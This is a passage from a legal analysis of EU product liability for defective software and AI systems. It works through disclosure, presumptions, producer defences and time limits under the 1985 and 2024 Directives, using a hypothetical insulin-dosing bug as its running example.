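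*Boston Scientific* is of limited use when every copy of a program shares a bug. The pacemaker ruling was needed because some devices in the series might have been sound. Copies of the same software version are normally identical, so proving a bug in one proves it in all. The ruling is more useful if the bug appears only on some hardware and the claimant's device is lost. The claimant would still have to show that the device belonged to the affected group and that its failure could be serious enough to justify the comparison with a pacemaker.

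The ruling also does not prove that the bug caused an injury. The insurers claimed the cost of operations to remove a risk, so they did not have to show that a pacemaker had failed. Software users will rarely have a similar expense, because developers can usually correct a bug remotely and for free. An implant that needs surgery to replace its firmware would be an exception.

### Who holds the evidence

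A claimant usually needs to know which version of the software was running, what data it received and what it did with them. The device may keep a log, but the fullest records are often on the developer's servers. The developer also has the source code, its change history, the test results and other customers' complaints. An automatic update may erase the faulty version from the claimant's device before she realises that it matters, so she should stop updates and keep the device.

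The 1985 Directive does not give the injured person a right to see the developer's records. National procedural law determines access, and English courts order much wider disclosure than German ones. The European Commission notes that the Court of Justice has allowed national rules under which consumers can demand information about a product's adverse effects. EU data protection law also entitles people to a copy of their personal data, though not to the source code. That copy should include the readings and doses in a patient's account.

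Opaque AI models make a defect harder to prove. An expert can find the faulty line in an ordinary program and show when it runs, but a neural network's behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers learned from data, and it may give different answers to the same question. The developer may also have replaced the model since the accident. The claimant does not have to explain why the model went wrong, just as the motorcyclist did not have to explain why his brakes did. But if some errors are unavoidable, one bad answer does not prove a defect. The claimant may need error rates from thousands of cases, which usually only the developer has.

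Causation can become a statistical problem. Suppose a model recommends a dangerous dose 3 times in 10,000, and a court decides that people are entitled to expect no more than 1 in 10,000. The developer could argue that a third of the injuries would have happened even with an acceptable model, and nobody can tell which third. A court might answer that each dangerous recommendation is itself the defect and that no further link is necessary, but the 1985 Directive does not settle the point.

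### How claims fared in practice

The external study for the Commission's 2018 evaluation found 798 product liability claims in national courts between 2000 and 2016. CMS's *EU Product Liability Directive still an adequate tool* reports that 476 of them (60%) succeeded and 322 (40%) failed. Failure to prove the defect accounted for 32% of rejections and failure to prove causation for another 21%, so problems of proof defeated roughly a fifth of all claims. The producer's defences accounted for only 10% of rejections. Proving the defect was the main difficulty in the Netherlands, while proving causation was the main difficulty in Spain.

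These figures are only a rough guide. The researchers relied on the databases available in each country, and the French sample left out first-instance judgments. The figures also leave out people who gave up because they could not afford an expert, and the majority of disputes, which never reached a judgment. In the evaluation's public consultation, respondents reported that 46% of claims ended in direct negotiation and 32% in court.

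They also provide almost no information about software. The researchers found only one case about emerging digital technology, a Bulgarian claim for about €800 over files lost when an external hard disk failed. The claimant lost because he could not prove that the files had been on the disk. In its *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2022)495* (2022), the Commission listed smart and AI-enabled products among those for which injured people found proof difficult.

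### Disclosure and presumptions under the 2024 Directive

The 2024 Directive keeps the burden of proof on the claimant but eases it. Under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets. It can also require the defendant to present the evidence in an understandable form, which matters when the evidence is a large amount of source code.

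Article 10 requires courts to presume a defect if any of these is true:

- the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence as ordered
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred
- an obvious malfunction during foreseeable use caused the damage

If the claimant establishes a defect and the damage is typical of that defect, the court must also presume causation. In especially complex cases, the court must presume the defect, causation or both if the claimant faces excessive difficulties in proving them despite disclosure and shows that they are likely. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions. *Sanofi Pasteur* does not preclude them, because it interpreted the 1985 text. The Law Commission has also proposed a presumption of defect for Britain.

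The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 for claims based on fault, for example against a company that used an AI system carelessly. It would have given claimants access to evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, a presumption that the defendant's fault had caused the system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement, and did so later that year. Claimants can still use the 2024 Directive against an AI system's manufacturer, but negligence claims against its users depend on national rules of proof.

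### Ana's evidence

Ana's software calculates a correction dose by subtracting her target glucose level from her reading and dividing the result by the amount one unit of insulin lowers her glucose. On 10 June she starts using a new meter that reports in milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). The meter shows 180, her target is 100 and one unit lowers her glucose by 40. The correct dose is (180 − 100) ÷ 40 = 2 units.

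The software stores her target as 5.6 millimoles per litre. Because of the bug, it does not convert that number to mg/dL and calculates a dose of (180 − 5.6) ÷ 40, or about 4.4 units. That is the dose for a target of 5.6 mg/dL, and doctors regard any level below 54 mg/dL as dangerous.

Proving the defect should be straightforward. Ana's expert can install the February update on a test device, enter the same readings and get 4.4 units every time. The developer may point out that the software is an approved medical device, but that approval is weak evidence that a later update calculates correctly.

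It is harder to prove that the error caused her collapse. A dose of 4.4 units is not unusual in itself, and low glucose has many other causes, including a missed meal, exercise or a second injection. She needs evidence of each step:

| What Ana must show | Possible evidence | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| The faulty version was running on 10 June | Update history | Ana or the developer |
| It calculated 4.4 units for her | Software log, or a test with her readings | Ana or the developer |
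| She received that dose | Pump log (versions A and B); her own account or an insulin pen with a memory (version C) | Ana or the pump's manufacturer |
| The dose made her collapse | Paramedics' glucose reading; records of meals and exercise | The hospital and Ana |

The third step is weakest in version C, where her own word may be the only evidence of how much she injected. If some records are missing, she can rely on *Sanofi Pasteur*. She had used the update for four months without trouble and collapsed on the day she changed meters, which is when the bug would first have affected her. Similar complaints from other users who had changed meters would strengthen the inference.

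Under the 2024 Directive, Ana could have asked the court to order the developer to disclose its logs. Once she proved the bug, the court would have presumed causation, because a collapse from low glucose is typical of an insulin overdose. The developer would then have had to show that something else caused the collapse. But in version B, the pump's log belongs to another manufacturer, and Article 9 would not cover it unless she sued that company too.

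## Answering the producer's defences and meeting the time limits

A claimant who has proved the damage, the defect and the causal link wins unless the claim is too late or the producer proves one of the six defences in Article 7. National courts cannot add to the list and must interpret it strictly, as the Court of Justice held in *Henning Veedfald v Århus Amtskommune* (2001). The defence for defects caused by compliance with mandatory regulations rarely helps a software developer, because safety rules for software usually set goals without prescribing the code.

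Article 8 allows a court to reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person's fault contributed to the damage. For example, a patient who ignored repeated warnings to install a software fix could lose part of her compensation.

### Putting software into circulation

A producer is not liable for a product that it did not put into circulation. The Directive does not define "put into circulation", and the meaning of the phrase was disputed in *Veedfald*. In November 1990 Henning Veedfald was due to receive his brother's kidney at a Danish hospital. Before the transplant, staff flushed the kidney with a fluid made by another hospital's dispensary. The fluid was defective and caused an artery to block, which made the kidney unusable. The county that owned both hospitals argued that the fluid had never left its control.

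The Court held that the county had put the fluid into circulation by using it. A patient has to enter the hospital's sphere of control to be treated, so it does not matter whether the hospital made the fluid or bought it. The defence mainly covers cases in which someone other than the producer, such as a thief, takes the product out of the manufacturing process.

The Court gave a more general definition in *O'Byrne v Sanofi Pasteur*, a case about a child's vaccine. According to its press release, *Judgment of the Court of Justice in Case C-127/04* (2006), a product is in circulation once it has left the producer's manufacturing process and entered a marketing process in the form in which the public can obtain it. On that test, a developer has not put a stolen prototype into circulation. A public beta probably is in circulation, even if it is labelled unfinished, because the developer offers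 it for people to use.

If Ana had used her dosing program through a browser, the developer could have argued that it never released a copy, because the program stayed on its servers. Ana would have had a good reply based on *Veedfald*, since she would have had to use the developer's server just as the patient in that case had to enter the hospital. Wagner relies on the judgment to reach the same conclusion under the 2024 Directive. But the fluid in *Veedfald* was obviously a product, and the Court stressed that the fluid was defective, not the treatment. The judgment would therefore help Ana only after she had persuaded the court that software can be a product.

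### Volunteers and component makers

Article 7(c) protects people who make and share products outside business. The producer must show that it did not make the product for sale or any other distribution with an economic purpose, and that it did not make or distribute it in the course of its business. A patient who writes dosing code at weekends and publishes it free of charge should meet both conditions.

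Charging little or nothing is not enough to establish this defence. A company is still acting in the course of its business when it gives away an app to collect data or sell advertising, or publishes free code to sell technical support. In *Veedfald* the county also relied on this defence, arguing that taxes paid for the treatment and the patient paid nothing. The Court held that public funding did not make the work charitable. A public hospital that writes an app for its patients is therefore unlikely to escape liability on this ground.

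Wagner doubts that the 2024 Directive needed its separate exemption for non-commercial open-source software, since its definition of supplying a product already requires a commercial activity.

A component maker has a defence if the defect is attributable to the design of the finished product or to instructions from that product's manufacturer. Suppose a pump company tells a software house that every glucose reading will arrive in millimoles per litre, then fits a sensor that reports milligrams per decilitre. The software house can use this defence, but the patient can still sue the pump company. The defence fails if the instructions were right and a programmer misread them.

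If another company builds a general-purpose AI model into a medical app, the model's supplier could similarly argue that the app's designer chose to use the model for dosing and left out the necessary checks. This argument is persuasive if the supplier warned against medical use, but much less so if it advertised the model for hospitals.

### The development-risks defence

Article 7(e) protects a producer that proves that scientific and technical knowledge at the time of release was not enough to discover the defect. Industry won this defence, among other concessions, in return for accepting no-fault liability. The producer is still liable for dangers that it could not have avoided with reasonable care, unless nobody could have known about them. Some governments thought this unfair to consumers, so Article 15 allows member states to exclude the defence. It also required the Council to decide,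 after a report due ten years later, whether to repeal the defence, and the Council kept it.

legalguide.ie's *Product Liability II* reprints much of Burton's 2001 judgment on infected blood, in which he names Luxembourg and Finland as states that had excluded the defence. Two other countries exclude it for particular products: France for those derived from the human body, and Spain for medicines and food. Software developers can therefore still use it in France and Spain.

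Under the 2024 Directive, states that want to keep an existing exclusion must notify the Commission by 9 December 2026. They can introduce new exclusions only for specific categories of products, and only if the exclusions are proportionate and serve a public interest.

The leading judgment on the defence is *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (1997). Under Britain's 1987 Act, the defence depended on whether "a producer of products of the same description" might be expected to have discovered the defect. The Commission argued that this turned no-fault liability into liability for negligence. In its view, a manufacturer could escape liability under the Act by showing that it had taken its industry's standard precautions, whereas the Directive required it to show that no one could have found the defect.

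The Court interpreted Article 7(e) as follows:

- The standard is the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge, not the usual practice of the producer's industry.
- The test is objective, so it does not matter what the particular producer knew or could have known.
- The knowledge must have been accessible when the producer put the product into circulation.

Britain nevertheless won, because the Commission had not proved that the Act clearly conflicted with this interpretation. The Act put the burden of proof on the producer and did not limit which knowledge counted. It also required judges to interpret it in line with the Directive, and the Commission could not cite a British judgment that had not done so. British courts now had to apply the strict test, so British producers gained little from the victory.

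The Court did not explain what makes knowledge accessible. Its Advocate General, Giuseppe Tesauro, thought that a single dissenting scientist's opinion could defeat the defence, but that a producer need not know of research published only in Chinese in a local journal in Manchuria. Burton suggested unpublished research kept inside one company as a better example of inaccessible knowledge.

Hogan Lovells' *The development risks defence* argues that online search and translation have made it unrealistic to call published research inaccessible, and that the difficulty now is finding the reliable papers among tens of thousands of results. This difficulty is unlikely to excuse a producer that missed a reliable paper, because the Court presumes that producers know what is accessible. For software, accessible knowledge should include a warning in a public bug tracker, but probably not a flaw that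 a security researcher found and told nobody about.

Some producers know about a danger but cannot tell which items have it. In *A and others v National Blood Authority and another* (2001), the blood service argued that it could not identify the infected bags. Burton J held that the development risks defence does not cover a known risk, even if the producer cannot find the defect in a particular item. The defence can protect a producer only until knowledge of the problem becomes accessible, and a producer that keeps supplying the product after that does so at its own risk.

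Courts in other countries had already ruled on similar facts. In 1995 Germany's Federal Court of Justice refused the defence to a mineral water company after a bottle with a hairline crack exploded, although the company had carried out seven inspections. In 1999 an Amsterdam court accepted the defence for blood infected with HIV, because the donor had caught the virus too recently for any test to detect it. Under Burton's reading, the defence would have failed in Amsterdam because the risk was known. His reading is more convincing, because otherwise a producer could knowingly distribute dangerous items and leave whoever received them to bear the loss.

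### Undiscovered bugs and learning systems

A bug can be discoverable even if nobody has discovered it. Programmers have known for decades that mixing up units is dangerous, and NASA lost a Mars probe that way in 1999. Ana's developer could have found its error by entering one reading in milligrams per decilitre and checking the answer by hand. The defence would fail even if every competitor tested its software just as badly.

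Article 7(e) protects a developer only if existing knowledge did not make it possible to find the defect, and the cost of looking is not an excuse. A developer with a subtler bug could argue that nobody can test every input. A program that takes two 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion possible pairs of inputs, and checking a billion pairs a second would take almost 600 years. But testers do not need to try every pair, because they can concentrate on boundary values and use tools that analyse the code itself. As bug-finding tools improve, fewer bugs in new programs will qualify for the defence.

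Whether a developer can use the defence depends largely on how broadly a court describes the defect. If the defect is "an error in the code", the risk is always known, and on Burton's reasoning no developer could use the defence. If it is the exact faulty line, almost every undiscovered bug would count as unknown. The sensible approach is to describe the defect by its type of error. The defence then remains available for new types, such as the flaw behind the attacks disclosed in January 2018, which steal secrets by exploiting how processors guess which instructions come next. The maker of a pump released in 2010 might have a defence if an attacker stole the pump's security key this way, unless earlier research had pointed to the danger.

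AI systems that learn from data are harder to classify. Their developers can truthfully say that nobody could have predicted a particular wrong answer. The claimant can reply that everyone knows such systems sometimes give wrong answers, so, as with the blood supply, the risk is known even though nobody can predict where it will appear.

The claimant has the better argument when the defect is an excessive error rate, because testing can measure it. If a model recommends a dangerous dose 3 times in 10,000, a test on 10,000 representative cases has about a 95% chance of revealing at least one such error. The developer's case is stronger if the model fails in a way no researcher had described. A court that preferred the Amsterdam decision to Burton's might also accept the defence more readily.

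If the system continues to learn after release, the developer may plead that the defect arose later. The claimant should answer that the product was already defective at release because its design allowed it to learn unsafe behaviour. The 2024 Directive supports this argument by making a product's ability to continue learning relevant to whether it is defective.

### Arguments over keeping the defence

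Supporters say that without the defence, companies would hesitate to release useful new products. Insurers can price a known risk from past claims but have no data on an unknown one. Hogan Lovells considers the defence important for makers of medicines, medical devices and other innovative products.

Opponents of the defence answer that the patient could not have known of the danger either, and that someone has to bear the loss. Under the Directive's own risk-spreading argument, that should be the producer. The defence is also hard to reconcile with the Directive's history. Discussion of the Directive began after thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects, and a company in a similar position today might argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm.

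The defence has probably mattered less in court than either side suggests, since few claims in the Commission's study failed because of any defence. The threat of a long dispute between experts may still have lowered some settlements. The case for keeping the defence is weaker for software than for drugs, because a developer can often monitor its program after release and correct it within days. The 2024 Directive keeps the defence but also requires courts to consider what was discoverable while the product remained within the manufacturer's control.

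### Defects that arrive in an update

Article 7(b) protects a producer if the defect probably did not exist when the producer put the product into circulation. Wagner explains that the rule is based on the assumption that a manufacturer controls a product until it is released, and that other people may damage, misuse or neglect it afterwards. Software updates undermine that assumption because the manufacturer itself can change the product years later.

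Ana's software was sound when she got it on 1 March 2025. An update introduced the bug eleven months later, so the producer will plead that the defect arose after release. The producer can easily prove this from its version history, although the same records will help Ana prove that the update was faulty.

Her best reply is that the update is a separate product, which the producer put into circulation on 1 February 2026 with the bug already in it. In versions B and C, this reply adds little difficulty, since she already has to show that an app is a product. In version A, she loses her main advantage, which is that the pump is a movable. The update reached the pump as a download, so a court that limits products to tangible things would hold that the only product was the pump, which was safe when it was released. A patient who bought a new pump in March 2026 with the same faulty code installed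 would not have this problem.

Ana could argue instead that a pump is not fully in circulation while its manufacturer can still rewrite the firmware. This argument fits the policy of the defence, which courts must interpret strictly. But it is hard to reconcile with *O'Byrne*, in which the Court wanted an objective starting point for legal certainty. If circulation were incomplete while updates continued, the ten-year cut-off might never start to run.

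She might also look for a flaw in the original design, such as the lack of any check on an update before the pump installs it. Otherwise she can plead negligence. In *LF v Sanofi Pasteur*, decided on 26 March 2026, the Court confirmed that a fault-based claim can run alongside one under the Directive if the alleged wrongdoing goes beyond the existence of a defect. William Fry's *Sanofi Pasteur SA* gives the example of a producer that knowingly leaves a defective product on the market. Releasing a dosing update without testing both units should also qualify, but Ana would have to prove that the producer did this.

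If a security hole made the pump unsafe by the standards of its release date, the pump was defective from the start. But if it became unsafe only because attackers improved, the 1985 Directive gives no remedy for the manufacturer's failure to send an update. Wagner notes that the Directive imposes no duty to monitor products, warn users or issue recalls after release.

The 2024 Directive settles both problems by making the defence depend on the manufacturer's control, which lasts as long as the manufacturer can supply updates itself or through someone else. While the manufacturer has that control, it cannot plead that the defect arose later if the cause was software, an update or the lack of an update needed for safety. Ana's producer would therefore lose this defence in all three versions. According to one of its recitals, the Directive does not oblige manufacturers to provide updates. Wagner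 finds this mysterious, since a manufacturer that fails to provide a necessary update may have to pay for the consequences.

### The two time limits

Under Article 10, a claimant has three years to start proceedings from when she knows, or should reasonably know, of the damage, the defect and the identity of the producer. Under Article 11, she must also start them within ten years of the release of the actual product that caused the damage, whether or not she knew that she had a claim.

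We assume that Ana could not reasonably have known about the bug until the developer announced it on 1 September 2026, and that the producer put her copy into circulation on the day she received it.

| Time limit | Starts | Ends |
|---|---|---|
| Three years from knowledge | 1 September 2026 | 1 September 2029 |
| Ten years from the original release | 1 March 2025 | 1 March 2035 |
| Ten years from the update, if it is a separate product | 1 February 2026 | 1 February 2036 |

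Her practical deadline for suing is 31 August 2029, because 1 September is a Saturday and countries count the last day differently. National law also determines what pauses the three-year period. In Germany, for example, negotiations between the parties pause it.

The ten-year cut-off would matter if Ana discovered the bug much later. If she learned of it in June 2034, the three years would run until June 2037, but her rights would end in March 2035, or in February 2036 if the update counts as a product. Treating the update as a product would therefore give her another eleven months as well as defeat the later-defect defence. In version A, the cut-off could come before March 2035, because the ten years may start when the pump leaves the factory for a wholesaler.

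The starting point of the ten-year period matters more for long-lasting devices. Suppose a manufacturer releases a heating controller on 10 January 2017, sends it a faulty update on 1 November 2026, and the controller causes a fire on 20 February 2027. If the period starts with the controller's release, the owner's rights ended about six weeks before the fire. If it starts with the update, they last until November 2036.

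The 2024 Directive only partly solves this problem. It holds the manufacturer liable for a defective update but restarts the ten-year period only after a substantial modification, which an ordinary update may not be. It also extends the cut-off to 25 years for people who could not sue in time because their injury was slow to appear.

The 1985 Directive has no such extension. *EU Judgment on Limitation and Long-stop provisions of the PLD* (Dilworth, 2026) describes *LF v Sanofi Pasteur*, in which a French patient received a vaccine on 20 March 2003, reported symptoms from 2004, was diagnosed in 2008 and sued in June 2020. The Court upheld the ten-year cut-off even for illnesses that develop gradually, and found it compatible with the right of access to a court. It also rejected the argument that the three-year period starts only when the patient's condition has stabilised. If Ana's collapse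 caused lasting harm that worsened until 2028, she would still have to sue by 2029, possibly before she knew the full extent of her injuries.

A claimant who sues the wrong company can also run out of time. Declan O'Byrne was vaccinated in November 1992, and his lawyers sued the English distributor about eight years later. They realised only in 2002 that its French parent had made the vaccine, and the parent argued that the ten years had expired. The Court held in 2006 that supplying a subsidiary does not start the ten-year period if the subsidiary is so closely involved in production that it counts as part of the producer.

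In a second ruling in 2009, the Court decided that a claimant generally cannot replace the original defendant with the producer after the ten years have passed. EUbusiness reports an exception where the producer wholly owns the supplier and in fact decided when to put the product into circulation. App developers often sell through local subsidiaries, so Ana should find out early which company made the program and sue both companies if she is unsure.
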